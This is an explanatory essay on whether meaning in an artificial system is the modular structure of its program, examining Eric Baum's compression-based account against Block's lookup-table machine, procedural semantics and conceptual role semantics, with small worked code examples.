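# Can meaning in an artificial system be identified with the modular structure of its program?

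## What it would mean for meaning to be program structure

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out. The instructions work on symbols, such as words and numbers, which are physically patterns of voltage. The people who write and use a program take its symbols to stand for things such as months, bank balances or chess pieces. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disputed whether the symbols stand for anything apart from what people read into them.

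One answer is that meaning lies in how the program is organised. A short program that copes with a vast range of situations has to be built from parts that it reuses. Those parts are useful because they exploit regularities in the world, and on this view, having meanings is having such parts. Eric Baum, a physicist who moved into machine learning, gave the fullest statement of this answer in 2004.

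### Form and meaning

Any such view has to deal with the fact that a machine works on the form of its symbols. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) makes this part of its definition of a symbol system. Such a system consists of physical tokens (scratches on paper, holes in a tape, events in a computer) and explicit rules that combine and recombine them purely by their shape. A person can systematically assign a meaning to the whole arrangement, but the rules make no use of it. For example, a calendar program runs exactly as before if the word "August" is replaced with "zxq" throughout. Harnad compares such a system to someone who has no language and must learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. The learner lacks grounding, which is whatever connects symbols to the things they stand for.

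Syntax concerns form, and consists of the rules for which combinations of symbols are well formed and what a system may do with them. Semantics concerns meaning. "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contain the same words in a different order and mean different things. The content of a sentence or an internal state is what it expresses or is about. The belief that Paris is north of London has a content, and the belief is true if Paris is north of London. Reference is the narrower relation between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking students what the word "red" means and getting answers about wavelengths, hexadecimal colour codes and the cells of the eye. A child needs none of that to pick out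 red things, which are what the word refers to.

The philosopher John Searle held that syntax by itself is neither sufficient for meaning nor what meaning consists in, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Several critics replied that a running program is more than syntax. Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add. When a machine runs the program, some of the machine's physical states cause others. The reply doesn't show that these states mean anything, but it does make clear that the dispute is about running programs rather than their texts.

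Operations driven only by the form of symbols can also respect their meaning. A machine can pass from "P and Q" to "P" by deleting characters, and if the first sentence was true, the second will be too. Jerry Fodor, who revived the idea that thinking takes place in an inner language, emphasized this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that he saw the mind as a "syntactic engine" whose transitions respect what its symbols mean, although only their form drives it. Others object that this leaves meaning with no role, and hold that what a symbol means can itself affect how a computation goes. Neither view by itself explains what fact about a machine gives its symbols one content rather than another, or any content at all.

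### Two ways to write down addition

Addition modulo 113 is a well-understood task that can help show what the organisation of a program could contribute. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and, if the sum is 113 or more, subtract 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

One way to program a machine to do this is with a lookup table, which stores every answer separately and shares nothing between cases. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, and each answer is one of 113 numbers. Specifying an answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. (An answer stored alone would need 7 bits, but packing many together brings the average down to about 6.82.) The whole table takes roughly 87,000 bits.

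The other way is to write

```
(a+b)%113
```

where the sign % stands for the remainder after division. That is nine characters, or 72 bits at 8 bits a character, and it gives the same 12,769 answers. It is a compact program, one much shorter than the list of cases it handles correctly.

Both figures are description lengths. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a language fixed in advance. If the language weren't fixed in advance, anyone could invent one in which the single letter T stands for the whole table, and claim a description of 8 bits. Baum fixes the language by choosing a machine. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes a passage from Baum's book in which the machine is the laptop Baum was typing on, and the most compact representation of some data is the shortest input that makes the laptop print it. Switching from one general-purpose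 language to another changes description lengths by at most the length of a translator between them, which doesn't depend on the size of the data.

The 72 bits also exclude the interpreter, the program that reads the nine characters and carries them out. An interpreter for a full programming language takes up megabytes, whereas the table would fit into 11 kilobytes. For this one task, the table is therefore smaller if the interpreter is counted. The formula is smaller when the interpreter is already there, or when its size is divided among many tasks.

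The formula is possible because the table is full of regularity. Since a + b equals b + a, nearly half the entries are repeats, and removing them leaves a table of 6,441 entries that takes about 44,000 bits. Each row is also the row above it shifted by one place. The formula uses all of this at once. Exploiting structure, as opposed to merely recording it, means using a regularity to act or compute well. It comes in degrees, since the half-size table uses only the first regularity. The difference between exploiting and recording also shows when the task changes. Moving from 113 to 127 takes a two-character edit to the formula, but the whole table has to be replaced.

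Most tables have no such formula. There are about 2 to the power 87,000 ways to fill in a table of this size and at most 2 to the power 72 texts of nine characters, so whichever language is fixed in advance, only a vanishing fraction of tables have a nine-character description. *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole "worlds", which it models as strings of data, and concludes that the great majority are random and cannot be compressed. A short program that gets a long list of cases right is therefore evidence that the cases have a pattern and that the program uses it. Baum and others connect this with success on new cases, but that connection needs a separate argument.

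### A calendar program

A nine-character program is too short to have parts worth discussing, so a slightly larger one makes a better example. Suppose a program must compute the hour some number of hours from now, the weekday some number of days from now, and the month some number of months from now. The hours are numbered from 0 to 23, the weekdays from 0 for Monday, and the months from 0 for January. The programming language has no built-in remainder operator.

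```
wrap(x, n):
    while x >= n: x = x - n
    while x < 0: x = x + n
    return x

hour(h, k):    return wrap(h + k, 24)
weekday(d, k): return wrap(d + k, 7)
month(m, k):   return wrap(m + k, 12)
```

The function wrap takes a number x and the length n of a cycle, and brings x back into the range from 0 to n − 1. Five hours after 22:00 is wrap(27, 24), which is 3. If months are numbered from 0 for January, six months after August is wrap(13, 12), which is 1, or February. Three months before February is wrap(−2, 12), which is 10, or November.

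Here wrap is a module, meaning a part of a program with a defined input and output that other parts can call and reuse. One part calls another by passing it an input and then using the output. The second line of wrap is not a module, because nothing else in the program can call it. The callers don't depend on how wrap does its job, so a programmer could replace its two loops with a single division, and hour, weekday and month would work as before. If she introduced a mistake into wrap, all three would go wrong together, so introducing a mistake into a part is a way to test whether it is shared.

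Sharing shortens the program. Without wrap, each of the three functions needs its own pair of loops:

```
hour(h, k):
    x = h + k
    while x >= 24: x = x - 24
    while x < 0: x = x + 24
    return x
```

Leaving out spaces and line breaks, three functions of this kind take 163 characters, and the version with wrap takes 133. The saving depends on reuse. For hours alone, the shared version is longer, at 74 characters against 54, because defining wrap takes 46. With two cycles, the shared version is four characters shorter, and every further cycle, such as minutes, adds about 30 characters rather than about 55. In general, if a module takes D characters to define, and each use takes c characters with the module and i without it, the module shortens the program once the number of uses exceeds D/(i − c). Pressure to keep a program short therefore favours parts that many tasks can share, provided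 the tasks have something in common. Wrap would hardly be worth defining in a language with a remainder operator, since the interpreter already contains it.

A trained network can contain something similar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 artificial neurons to add in questions about months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. In this case, though, these neurons do the adding, and the wrapping-round happens later.

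In the calendar program, the number 4 stands for four in the morning in `hour`, Friday in `weekday` and May in `month`. Only the part of the program that operates on the number differs. One might therefore say that the parts carry the meanings, so that `wrap` means repeating in a cycle and `month` means a month.

### Evidence, explanation and identity

Suppose a machine correctly answers what month comes six months after August, and an engineer finds something like wrap inside it. She might draw any of three conclusions about meaning, some much stronger than others.

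The most cautious claim is that module structure is evidence of meaning. A machine that only recited stored answers would have no use for wrap, so finding wrap in a machine makes it more likely that its word "month" has to do with months. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reasons this way about understanding. It uses the term "principled understanding" for cases where a model has found a procedure that generates the right output for a whole class of inputs, instead of memorising countless pairs of inputs and outputs. Good evidence can occasionally mislead, so a few odd cases don't weaken this claim.

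Someone could go further and hold that module structure explains how a system comes to have meaning. Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, offers such a hypothesis. He defines understanding a domain as the ability to produce programs rapidly for new problems in it, and proposes that this ability "arises through Occam's Razor", the preference for short descriptions. Conciseness here causes understanding but is not identical to it. Such an explanation allows that meaning could also arise in other ways, and that modules might produce it only in combination with other things, such as sensors or a history of use.

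The identity claim is that for a system to have meanings just is for its program to contain modules that exploit structure in the world. An engineer who has found the modules has therefore found the meanings, and there is no further fact to look for. Baum (2004) words the claim as an identity in *What is Thought?*, the summary of a talk on his book: "Meaning is the computational exploitation of the compact underlying structure of the world". A few lines later, though, he uses causal language, saying that meaning "results from" finding a compact enough program, so his phrasing supports both readings. The identity reading is the bolder of the two, and critics have more reason to attack it.

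Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, defend a view that is easy to mistake for the identity claim. They argue that to credit a language model with understanding is to make a claim about its internal organisation. But they judge that organisation by whether the model's internal states, "under an independently warranted interpretation", match the structure of the subject, so the interpretation has to come from something other than the organisation itself. They explain when a system that has contents handles them well enough to deserve trust, but leave open what gave it those contents.

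If the identity claim is true, module structure is perfect evidence of meaning, but it could be excellent evidence even if the claim is false. An identity has no exceptions. For example, the morning star and the evening star are both Venus, so a spacecraft that lands on one has landed on the other. Likewise, the identity claim is false if the right kind of modules can exist without meaning, or if meaning can exist without them.

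The function month also illustrates how a module could lack meaning. The Western musical scale has twelve semitones, so without its name the function is identical to one that moves a note up by k semitones. If nothing in the program determines whether it is about months or notes, then the module exploits a real regularity but has no definite reference. A defender can answer that the example is too small, and that a program which also dealt with seasons, rent and the lengths of months would not be ambiguous in this way. That may be true, but the defender has to show it.

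In a review of Fodor's book on the language of thought, Dennett gave an apparent counterexample. A designer of chess programs said of a rival's program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, yet no part of the program contained any such statement. If the remark was literally true, the program had a content that no module carried. Fodor answered by distinguishing the representations in a system from the rules that govern them. The chess program represents positions on the board, but it never uses a rule about queens, so there is no reason to expect one inside it. A defender of the identity claim can give the same answer, but must then say that the program did not strictly think what the designer said it thought, even though the designer's remark could be used to predict its play.

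Several disputes bear on whether the identity claim can survive such cases. One is whether being compact makes a program understand anything that a lookup table with the same answers does not. Another is whether program search, which means learning by looking through possible programs for one that fits the data or earns reward, finds reusable modules like wrap in practice or only short programs that happen to work. A third is whether a system has just one module structure, since the claim requires a fact about which parts are the modules. For neural networks, whose programs nobody wrote, it also matters what researchers have found inside.

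## Eric Baum's proposal: meaning as the use of compact structure

Baum's book *What Is Thought?* tries to explain minds as programs, and covers evolution, planning, language and consciousness. Baum takes the general idea that meaning lies in the reusable parts of a short program, and adds that evolution produced the program and that words are labels for its parts.

### From a compact world to reusable parts

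The world has compact structure if a short description accounts for a great many cases. Baum gives chess and Go as examples, since each has a short set of rules but an enormous number of possible positions. A player could never learn what to do in every position separately, but one who notices that a knight attacking two pieces at once will usually win one of them can use this in games nobody has played before. Physical objects also have regularities. Whether they are cups, rocks or animals, they mostly keep their shape, move along continuous paths and affect what they touch.

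A compact description isn't necessarily useful, though. Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, points out that the basic equations of particle physics fit on a single sheet of paper but would be little help in designing a jet airplane, because a useful program also has to finish in a reasonable time. He thinks Baum's argument survives because nature has many intermediate levels of description, such as molecules, solids and people, and fast programs exist for dealing with them. "Compact" therefore has to mean fast enough to use as well as short, but Hsu finds it unclear how Baum's measure of compactness, description length, takes running time into account.

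According to machine learning theory, a short program that agrees with enough examples of a concept will probably classify new examples correctly too, because there are few short programs and a wrong one is unlikely to fit a long list of examples by luck. Baum extends this from classifying examples to acting in the world. He calls the extension a conjecture, and the learning theorems don't cover it. Eduard Barbu explains in a 2004 review for the LINGUIST List that Baum requires the program only to be sufficiently shorter than the data, not the shortest possible.

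A program that handles many different tasks has to reuse code to stay short. An animal has to find food, avoid cliffs and keep track of its rivals, and if each task had its own code, the program would grow with every task. Shortness alone doesn't require modules. Sharing `wrap` made the calendar program shorter, but the formula for adding modulo 113 was short without having any parts to reuse.

Baum then infers that the reused modules capture real concepts. He reasons that when a module helps with many different tasks, this is probably not an accident but a result of something the tasks have in common, which the module handles. Hours, weekdays and months can all use `wrap` because all three are cycles. This inference is the weakest step in the argument. Most large programs contain a routine that frees memory, and other parts call it constantly, but it handles a feature of the computer, not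 of the world outside. Reuse is therefore a clue that a module exploits structure in the world, but someone still has to check that it does.

Baum thinks metaphor supports the inference because he explains metaphor as code reuse. People speak of spending, saving and wasting time, and they also plan their hours much as they plan their money. If one module manages limited supplies of any kind, then both the words and the planning come from applying it to hours instead of money. Barbu quotes a similar idea about chess from the book, where the mind breaks the game down into "localized objects that interact causally". Humans didn't evolve to play chess, but a player can apply code that evolved for handling physical objects.

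### The genome as source code

Baum locates the short program in DNA, not in the brain. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable that the machine can run. In his analogy, the genome is the source code and the brain embodies the executable.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it takes 2 bits, and the whole genome takes 750 megabytes. According to Palermo, Baum estimated that the program in it takes up only about 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits. The book compares DNA that plays no part in development to comments in source code, which a compiler skips. Baum also estimated that roughly 10³⁵ creatures took part in the trial and error that led to humans. A record with one bit for each creature would be about 10²⁷ times as long as the program. Palermo warns that this comparison is loose, because evolution wasn't fitting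 a fixed set of data and nobody can say whether humans or ants are fitter.

Baum also uses these numbers in a second argument for modules. Trying every program one by one, evolution could have covered only those up to about 116 bits long in 10³⁵ trials, and the genome is far longer. Evolution must have searched more efficiently, and Baum thinks it did so by rearranging units that already did something useful. The gene *ey*, for example, amounts to an instruction to build an eye at a certain place. In a later paper, Baum adds that changing one base pair in a fly's genome can produce an extra pair of wings in place of its small balancing organs, or legs in place of antennae. Most of these flies would fare badly, but a random change to a program without modules would hardly ever produce a whole working leg.

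The analogy with source code leaves it unclear which program has the meanings. The argument from compactness concerns the genome, but the program that runs when someone thinks about cups is in the brain. Compilation can eliminate modules. For example, a compiler may copy a short function's code into every place that calls it so that the program runs faster, leaving no separate function in the executable. Brains also contain much that people learned and the genome didn't specify. Baum adds the hypothesis that the genome gives the brain biases that lead it to build a similar hierarchy of modules. This may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the shortness of the genome.

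### Words and the modules they call

In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, written in 2008 for a 2009 conference, Baum distinguishes concepts from modules. A concept is a word or other mental construction that someone might think has a meaning, in that it corresponds to a recognisable function in the world. A module is the procedure that computes the concept, so concepts are names that invoke modules. In the calendar program, the name `wrap` would be the concept and the three lines of code beneath it would be the module.

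Baum illustrates the difference with Microsoft Word. People who open Word know why they are opening it and what to expect from it, but have little idea of its code. He thinks people are in the same position with their own minds. They can call a module by name, say why they are calling it and give examples of its inputs and outputs, but they can't see how it works. This would explain why almost nobody can write down a procedure for recognising a cup, even though almost anyone can recognise one. Baum hoped to build software by having people supply the names and examples while an automatic search produced the modules. For the search, he preferred his own evolutionary system, Hayek.

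Learning a word then mostly means attaching a label to a module, which is how Baum explains why children learn words so quickly. Constructing the module is the hard part, and evolution did most of that work in advance. Sentences get their meanings when the modules for their words call one another, and grammar determines which calls which. Some words, such as "leap year", need modules that no child is born with. Baum accounts for these by treating speech as a way to pass on programs. An adult can explain a leap year in terms of days and years, and the child builds a new module out of old ones. Baum attributes most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence to modules that people have accumulated this way.

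Aarre Laakso, who reviewed the book for *Metapsychology* in 2004, objects that Baum takes too much of this to be innate. According to Baum, linguists agree that humans evolved specifically to learn language, but Laakso replies that there is no such consensus. Baum's theory of words could hold without this claim, since labels would be just as easy to attach if infants had built the modules through general learning during their first year.

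Because callers can't see inside a module, a programmer could replace `month` with a table of 144 answers, one for each month and each shift of up to eleven months, just as she could rewrite the inside of `wrap`. For those inputs, the rest of the program would work as before. Likewise, two people whose modules for "cup" work differently inside can still mean the same thing by the word, and surely do. Under the identity claim, a word must then get its meaning from what its module does for the rest of the program, and the demand for compactness has to apply to the program as a whole, not to each module.

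### Acting on a simulation

Modules that only call one another could form a closed system, like Harnad's dictionary. To avoid this, Baum proposes a domain simulation, an internal model of the relevant part of the world that plays the role of mental imagery. It typically has two or three dimensions of space and one of time. Modules search the simulation for patterns and act on it, and each can test actions on its own copy. The system keeps modules that accomplish something in the simulation. If the simulation is faithful, these modules also do something meaningful in the real world, which is what Baum means by "grounded."

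In *Relevance Based Planning*, another paper for the same conference, Baum gives the example of a Rube Goldberg device, a machine that does something simple through a long and absurd chain of steps. Someone who has never seen the device can work out from a drawing whether it will function. She imagines each step, such as a ball rolling or a bird taking off, using a procedure that roughly predicts how such things behave. She may never think about a faucet in the drawing, because no chain of causes reaches it. Baum designed a planning method along these lines by watching himself solve Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

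He contrasts this with programs that reason from logical axioms, such as "cups hold liquid". For such a program, "cup" is just a token. It can't infer anything about an object that none of its axioms mention, whereas a physics simulation can compute from the object's structure what will happen when someone drops or rotates it. Axioms also lead to the frame problem, the difficulty of saying what stays the same when something changes. A logical program needs further axioms to infer that moving a cup doesn't change the colour of the table. A simulation doesn't need them, because running it forward changes only the things that some cause affects.

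Baum makes a good case that simulations generalise better, but the contrast with logical programs is less sharp than he suggests. The laws of motion are general statements too, so a logical program that contained them and a description of the new object's shape could in principle derive the same results, though probably much more slowly. A simulation also can't predict anything that depends on what its designer left out. For example, the ball-and-spring models Baum mentions can't be used to find out that a mushroom is poisonous.

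The simulation doesn't fully explain reference. Baum says that its causal structure is grounded because "it corresponds to reality", but he doesn't explain what makes it correspond to one thing rather than another. The equations for a weight bouncing on a spring are the same as those for current in a simple electrical circuit, so a simulation that contains them models both equally well. The example of months and musical notes raised the same problem for modules. In the software Baum proposed, people choose the domain and supply the simulation. For robots, he adds that a perceptual front end would have to convert sensory input into states of the simulation. If designers or sensors are needed to determine what the simulation is about, then the modules don't determine it by themselves.

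### Two definitions of understanding

In 2004, Baum equated understanding with exploiting the underlying structure of problems, whereas the conference paper defines it as the ability to rapidly produce programs for new problems. The first definition concerns how a program works and the second concerns what it can do, and a program can meet either one without meeting the other.

Baum remarks that a chess program can evaluate almost any position accurately with a handful of lines of code that search ahead and score the positions reached. Such a program understands a good deal about chess by the 2004 definition, but it's not clear that it understands anything by the later one, because it produces moves and not programs. If the rules change, a human programmer has to adapt it, as Baum says people can easily do to make it play Othello. A defender could call each sequence of moves a small program,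 but by that standard a pocket calculator also writes programs.

The opposite case is a computer so fast that it could try every possible program, in order of length, until it found one that solved the problem. It would produce programs rapidly in any domain without exploiting anything about that domain. Nobody can build this computer, because the number of programs doubles with every added bit, and Baum relies on this fact when he argues that evolution can't have searched blindly. For any machine that could exist, producing programs rapidly probably does require exploiting structure, but this follows from limited computing power and not from what the words mean.

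Baum connects the two definitions through what he calls Occam programs, which are so concise that they either generalise to new problems or can be rapidly modified to solve them. It seems best to read the 2004 definition as an account of what meaning is, and the later one as a description of an ability that comes from having enough meaning. The identity claim depends only on the 2004 definition.

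The later definition also implies that evolution understands. Many readers will find this hard to accept, which gives them a reason to reject the definition. In the book, Baum describes evolution as learning and designing, and Laakso assumed that he didn't mean this literally. In the conference paper, Baum does seem to mean it. He argues that evolution rapidly searches through meaningful changes for ones that solve new problems, and so, "according to our definition, evolution understands".

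### Block's lookup-table machine

A thought experiment published by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981 clarifies what the 2004 definition adds. Block was objecting to the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and has to work out which is which. Block imagined programmers listing every possible one-hour conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with the conversation so far, picks one and types out the next line.

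The machine would pass the test by looking up its replies in a table, which would be too large for anyone to build. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge to 500 characters at a time, and even with only the 26 letters and a space there are more than 10⁷¹⁵ possible opening messages of that length. But Block's point doesn't depend on building the machine. He judged that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", although its replies would be as sensible as a person's.

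Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, though that processing need not resemble ours. Block argues that if we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms were different. His conclusion leaves open what the Martians have that a lookup table lacks.

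Baum answers that the table stores every conversation separately and exploits no structure in the world, while a Martian has some compact program whose modules do exploit it, even if they aren't the modules humans have. On his theory, two systems with the same behaviour can therefore differ in understanding, because one exploits that structure and the other doesn't. Barbu notes that Baum can escape the lookup-table objection this way because he relies on Occam's razor. McDermott reports that David Dowe and Alan Hájek had already proposed in the 1990s that a machine taking the Turing test should also have to be of reasonable size, so that it must compress information about the world. Ruling out the table doesn't show that every compact program understands, and Laakso doubts that they all do, since WinZip compresses files without understanding anything in them.

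Only the 2004 definition has this advantage. Under the later definition, an even larger table that stored a finished program for every problem that might come up would count as understanding, because it could deliver the right program as fast as it could look it up.

McDermott disputes that Block's machine is obviously mindless. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its answers in advance and storing them. An automatic procedure could in principle do this to a program that models a human mind, and continue until only a table was left. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the optimised version with them too. The identity claim implies instead that the meanings disappear along with the modules, even though every reply stays the same.

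In Baum's account of habit, people in a new situation may have to go back to definitions and think slowly, and later they store methods that work fast and without conscious thought. The software he proposed would do the same, and would return to the definition of a concept whenever its stored methods failed. Someone who knows her multiplication tables by heart can still work out 13 × 17. She loses no understanding by storing answers, because she still has the slower method. Block's machine has no slower method, but it will never need one within the hour. Whether it understands then depends on whether a capacity it would never use can matter to meaning. Baum has to say that it can, and McDermott's argument challenges that claim.

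Block's example helps Baum only if Block diagnosed it correctly. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If he is right, the machine and the person don't really behave alike, and the example gives no reason to examine their internal processes.

### Objections about modules and words

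Baum writes on page 3 of the book that executing a computer program is always equivalent to pure syntax. Barbu asks how a mind can have semantics if it is a running program. Baum can answer that some syntactic processes exploit the compact structure of the world and that these have semantics, though "pure" would then be a poor choice of word.

Laakso's more serious complaint is that Baum never analyses the concept of a module. Baum suggests at one point that modules correspond to small regions of the brain, although most people who think the mind is modular mean that it has distinct functions, not distinct places. He also argues that the mind should be modular because modularity is good engineering practice. Laakso finds this odd, since Baum insists elsewhere that engineering isn't always the best way to solve a problem.

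Baum has better arguments for modularity than that one, including the argument from length and his later discussion of limbs, neither of which depends on how engineers like to work. In a developing limb, muscles attach to whatever bones are there, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that lack oxygen, so the parts can change one at a time. If the genome specified each of these parts separately, a change that improved the bones wouldn't help without matching changes to all the others.

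The conference paper defines a module as the procedure that someone would summon to compute a concept, and a concept as something that one might think has a meaning. Explaining meaning in terms of modules is then circular. A defender can avoid this by using the programmer's definition, under which `wrap` counts as a module because other parts of the program can call it. Baum doesn't put it like this, although his example of Microsoft Word fits. This definition doesn't refer to meaning or to places in the brain. It does assume that there is a fact about which parts of a brain call which, and Barbu points out that Baum has no theory of what it takes for a physical system to implement a program.

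Barbu also asks how most of our concepts can be innate if they have to fit into 10 megabytes of DNA. The calendar program takes about 1,000 bits, so 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, could hold some 75,000 programs of that length. But recognising a face surely takes more code than finding a month, and the same DNA also has to build the rest of the body. Baum himself offers a better reply. After saying that the human mind starts out with its modules, he immediately qualifies this to "detailed bias to learn them". The genome doesn't have to contain finished concepts, just as it doesn't have to contain the position of every blood vessel. It only has to start a search that will reliably arrive at the right concepts.

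This answers Barbu but makes it harder to answer Laakso, who asks what Baum means when he says that much of our concept structure is "biased in". If a bias is just a disposition to learn some things more easily than others, then the genome contains no concepts, and the claim that most concepts are innate becomes a claim about what children find easy to learn. Baum can accept this version, but it means that the modules he identifies with meanings first exist in the brain. The 10 megabytes are then evidence about where those modules came from, not a measure of the program that contains them.

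Barbu's last difficulty is ambiguity. If words are labels for modules, then "bank" labels at least two, and something has to select the right one. Baum doesn't discuss this in his conference paper, but the design he describes there suggests a reply. Every call to a module depends on the current state of the simulation, and modules become active when they recognise a pattern in it. After "she rowed across the river", the simulation contains a boat and some water, so the module for riversides has a pattern to recognise and the one for financial institutions doesn't. Many programming languages have a simple version of this in the + sign, which adds its inputs if they are numbers and joins them if they are text.

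The reply works when earlier words have established the context. It works less well for "the bank by the river was closed", where "river" points to the wrong module and the listener has to know that riversides don't usually close. She could try both modules in the simulation and keep the one that makes sense, which is the kind of search Baum favours, but neither he nor anyone else has shown that this search is fast enough for ordinary speech. Even if it is, a word on its own has several candidate modules instead of a single one as its meaning, and what it means on a given occasion depends on the state of the whole system.

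## Other accounts that locate meaning in a system's internal organisation

### Words as procedures

Procedural semantics, which developed in the late 1960s and 1970s around programs that answered questions in English, is a precursor of Baum's idea that a word is a name for a procedure. On this view the meaning of an expression is a program. In an example from Piantadosi's *The Computational Origin of Representation* (2020), the meaning of the question of how many US presidents have had a first name beginning with T might be a program that searches a database of presidents for the answer. William Woods, who worked on such programs, defended the idea as a general account of meaning in *Procedural semantics as a theory of meaning* (1981).

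The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird based his 1977 version on the way computers handle programming languages. On this account, a listener first compiles a sentence into a program and then executes it. A listener can do the first without the second, which helps the theory explain how people understand requests they don't carry out. For example, someone asked to count the grains of sand on a beach can understand the request and sensibly decline.

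In procedural semantics, as in the identity claim, a word's meaning is part of a program. Baum also requires that part to exploit structure in the world, and to belong to a program that is short for the number of cases it handles. Procedural semantics has no such requirement, so even a procedure that looks up its answer in a table can be a meaning. Unless its supporters add something like Baum's condition, they have no reason to deny meaning to Block's conversation machine. The two views can also differ about when people mean the same thing. On one version of procedural semantics, the meaning of "red" is the procedure that a speaker uses to apply the word in a given context. Someone who judges by eye and someone who uses a colour meter then mean different things by "red", at least in the finest detail. For Baum they could mean the same thing, since the rest of the program has no access to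 a module's internal workings.

Fodor's 1978 paper "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" attacked the approach. Dennett (1991) describes its target in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* as artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular. One of Fodor's objections is that programs compile into machine code, which isn't about the world. The `month` function from the calendar program, for example, compiles into instructions to fetch a number from a memory location, add another number, compare the result with 12 and perhaps jump back a few steps. If these instructions are about anything, they are about the computer's memory. Translating English into them replaces one set of uninterpreted symbols with another, as looking up words in Harnad's Chinese–Chinese dictionary does.

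Fodor's other objection is that one program may serve two subject matters. The function that moves a month forward also moves a musical note up by semitones. If a word's meaning were simply its procedure, the words for these two operations would be synonyms.

Johnson-Laird replied to Fodor in the same year, and Fodor responded with *In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979). Supporters of procedural semantics have a fairly good answer to the point about machine code. The same function compiles into different instructions on a laptop and on a phone, so nobody should identify its meaning with either set. They can identify it instead with the procedure described at the level where it takes a month and returns a month. However, this description assumes that the numbers stand for months, which is what Fodor wanted explained.

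The best answer to both objections is probably that a procedure can include looking and acting. If the procedure for "red" starts at a camera, the same code attached to a microphone is part of a different procedure. The presidents example shows why the connection to the world matters, since the question was about presidents and the program only has access to records. Woodrow Wilson's first name was Thomas, but if the database lists him as Woodrow, the program will miss him and count only Jefferson and Theodore Roosevelt. Defenders of the identity claim can't use this answer so easily, because cameras and presidents aren't modules of the program.

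### Meaning by conceptual role

In conceptual role semantics, a symbol or internal state gets its content from its conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and uses in which it takes part, rather than from one procedure per word. For example, nothing about the letters OR makes them mean "or". Piantadosi explains that OR differs from AND in how it interacts with other symbols, particularly TRUE and FALSE. Given one TRUE and one FALSE, OR returns TRUE and AND returns FALSE.

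Ned Block, who invented the conversation machine, was one of the main advocates of this view in the 1980s. In a passage that Piantadosi quotes, Block recalls his first physics course, which introduced "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once. He learned how the new terms related to each other and to some old ones, and how to get the right numbers when a question used them, but he never learned definitions of them in words he already knew.

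Piantadosi also imagines looking inside an alien's computer and finding the bit pattern 11010. As an ordinary binary number, this is 26. Nearly all modern computers negate a number by swapping its 0s and 1s and then adding 1, and under that convention the pattern is −6. Under two conventions that earlier computers used, it is −5 or −10. Nobody could tell which number is right without knowing how the computer's operations treat the pattern.

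A single operation may not be enough to determine what a pattern represents. Suppose the alien's computer has a circuit that adds five-bit patterns and drops anything carried past the fifth place. Adding 00001 to 11010 gives 11011, which is 27 if 11010 is 26, and −5 if 11010 is −6. On either reading, every answer the circuit gives is correct modulo 32, meaning that it equals the true sum or differs from it by a multiple of 32. The adding circuit is a module and exploits a regularity, but by itself it doesn't determine whether it is handling negative numbers. A circuit that tests which of two numbers is larger would rule out one of the readings, because it has to treat 11010 as either above or below zero.

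The identity claim and conceptual role semantics both hold that content depends on how a system works inside. The identity claim locates content in modules, while conceptual role semantics locates it in a symbol's role, meaning its relations with the rest of the system. A symbol can have a role whether or not any part of the system can be called separately, and whether the inference rules are compact or long and repetitive. Baum may be closer to conceptual role semantics than the identity claim suggests, because what a module does for the rest of the program is a conceptual role. He would then differ mainly in requiring the program to be compact.

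Block thought meaning had two factors, a symbol's role inside the head and its connection to the world. He included the second partly because of Twin Earth cases, in which two people's thoughts about "water" have the same role but the liquids around them are different.

### Truth values and seasons from two symbols

Piantadosi complains that theories of conceptual role have been vague about what a role is. He tries to fix this by constructing symbols that have nothing except their roles. He writes them in combinatory logic, a notation that logicians developed in the early twentieth century, in which every expression can consist of the two symbols S and K with brackets. There are only two rules:

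```
K x y    →  x
S x y z  →  (x z) (y z)
```

K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, applies each of the first two to the third, and then applies the first result to the second. An expression without enough inputs stays as it is until it gets more. Combinations of S and K can carry out any computation that an ordinary program can.

Church encoding, which takes its name from the logician Alonzo Church, is the trick of picking expressions that behave under these rules like the things one wants to represent. A very small domain consists of two truth values and the operation that swaps them. Piantadosi encodes it as follows:

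```
true   =  K K
false  =  K
not    =  S (S K S) (K K)
```

By the rule for S, `not x` becomes `(S K S x) (K K x)`. The first bracket turns into `K x (S x)`, which is just x, and the second turns into K. So `not x` always reduces to `x K`, and two short calculations follow:

```
not true   →  K K K  →  K  =  false
not false  →  K K          =  true
```

The expressions now do what negation does, although neither S nor K has anything to do with truth. Piantadosi also encodes "and" and "or" this way.

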